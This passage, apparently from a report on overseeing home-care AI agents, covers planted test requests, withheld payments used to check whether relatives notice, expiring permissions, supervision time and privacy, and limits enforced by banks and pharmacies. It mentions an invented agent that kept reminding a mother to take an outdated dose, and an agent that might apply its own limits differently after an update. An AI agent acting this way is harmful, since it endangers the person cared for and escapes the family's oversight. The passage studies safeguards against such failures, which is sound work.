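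Insurers have a financial reason to prevent expensive accidents, and could offer a discount to families who have a backup contact and take part in tests. But they could also refuse a claim because someone missed an alert. Families might then avoid the tests or hide mistakes, so it would be better for insurers to pay an independent reviewer than to do the reviews themselves. Insurers also have little reason to care about harms they don't pay for, such as loneliness.

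Relatives know the person better than any of these organisations do, but they are often tired or busy, and it is unrealistic to ask them to check how closely they are paying attention.

| Measure | Who could run it at home | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alerts | Supplier, with settings the family chooses | Hospitals |
| Protected time for visits | Relative or care service | Arithmetic and staff accounts |
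| Planted tests | Supplier or care service | Hospitals and airports |
| Outside review of logs | Care service or independent reviewer | Feedback to hospital staff |
| Checks without the system | Relative or visiting care worker | Colonoscopy, with mixed results |
| Named person and deputy | Family, with a care service as backup | Simulated teams of AI agents |
| Expiry date | Supplier builds it in, family decides | One English trust's contract |

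None of this evidence comes from private homes, so families should treat all seven measures as untested there.

An AI agent would need different tests. The supplier could occasionally add a harmless fake request to those the son is asked to approve, such as a payment to a company his mother has never used, and cancel it whatever he answers. This would show whether he reads the requests, but not whether he notices what the agent leaves out. To test that, the supplier could leave one real payment out of a weekly summary and reveal it a few days later. He and his mother would have to agree to both tests in advance.

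Permissions could also expire. Every three months, and after any major update, the agent would lose its authority to make payments without asking until the son renewed it. If renewing took one click, it would soon become another request he approves without reading. It would be more useful to show him five of the agent's recent decisions, with the original bills and letters, before he decides.

### When more checking is too much

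A family may reasonably object that they got an agent to reduce their work. In the invented example, reviewing all the agent's actions would take the son about 43 hours a year. Reading a five-minute weekly summary takes a little over four hours, and spending 20 minutes a month with the bank statement and medicine list would add another four. He can manage that, but a woman who also looks after two children and works nights may not be able to. If supervision takes more than she can give, she might abandon the system or feel guilty about an accident she could not have prevented.

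Checks also intrude on the person receiving care. A test visit at night can wake them, and a log of how quickly a daughter responds also reveals when her father gets up. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues point out that clinicians may ask for detailed data while residents prefer strict limits on what a system records and shares. They recommend storing summaries instead of raw data, and showing people what a system senses and who can see it. If the mother in the example can make the decision, she should be able to accept some risk in exchange for privacy, just as patients in some English trusts can decline a camera under opt-in policies.

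Families can reduce both problems by testing the overseer instead of the person receiving care. A fake alert on a daughter's phone doesn't have to disturb her father, as long as she learns it was a test before she rings him or drives to his house. Families can also save the most careful checks for actions that could do serious harm, such as a change of dose, and accept that a few small mistakes will go unnoticed.

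### Limiting what an agent can do

Another proposal is to restrict what the agent can do, so that safety depends less on someone watching it. The mother's bank could block any payment above a set amount or to a company she has not paid before. The agent could order repeat prescriptions, but only the pharmacy or doctor could change a dose. It could read letters but not answer them. The bank and the pharmacy should enforce these limits themselves, because an agent that enforces its own limits might apply them differently after an update.

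A spending limit works as well on the thousandth payment as on the first, unlike human attention. But people can loosen it, as the son in the example did when he let the agent make any payment under £150. Families may also choose poor rules at the start. In Yan's experiment, people who set rules in advance let more unauthorised actions through than people who judged each action. Suppliers could help by starting with strict limits and making any relaxation temporary.

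Strict limits make an agent less useful. If it has to stop at every unfamiliar bill, the family will still do much of the work they wanted to hand over. For someone with no relatives nearby, a blocked payment might leave them without heating.

Limits on actions also don't prevent omissions. The agent in the example broke no spending or prescription rule when it kept reminding the mother to take her old dose. A useful limit would make each reminder expire unless the agent had recently confirmed the dose with the doctor's surgery. But if the reminder stopped, she might take no tablets, so the expiry would have to trigger a call to her son or the pharmacy, and somebody would have to be available to answer.
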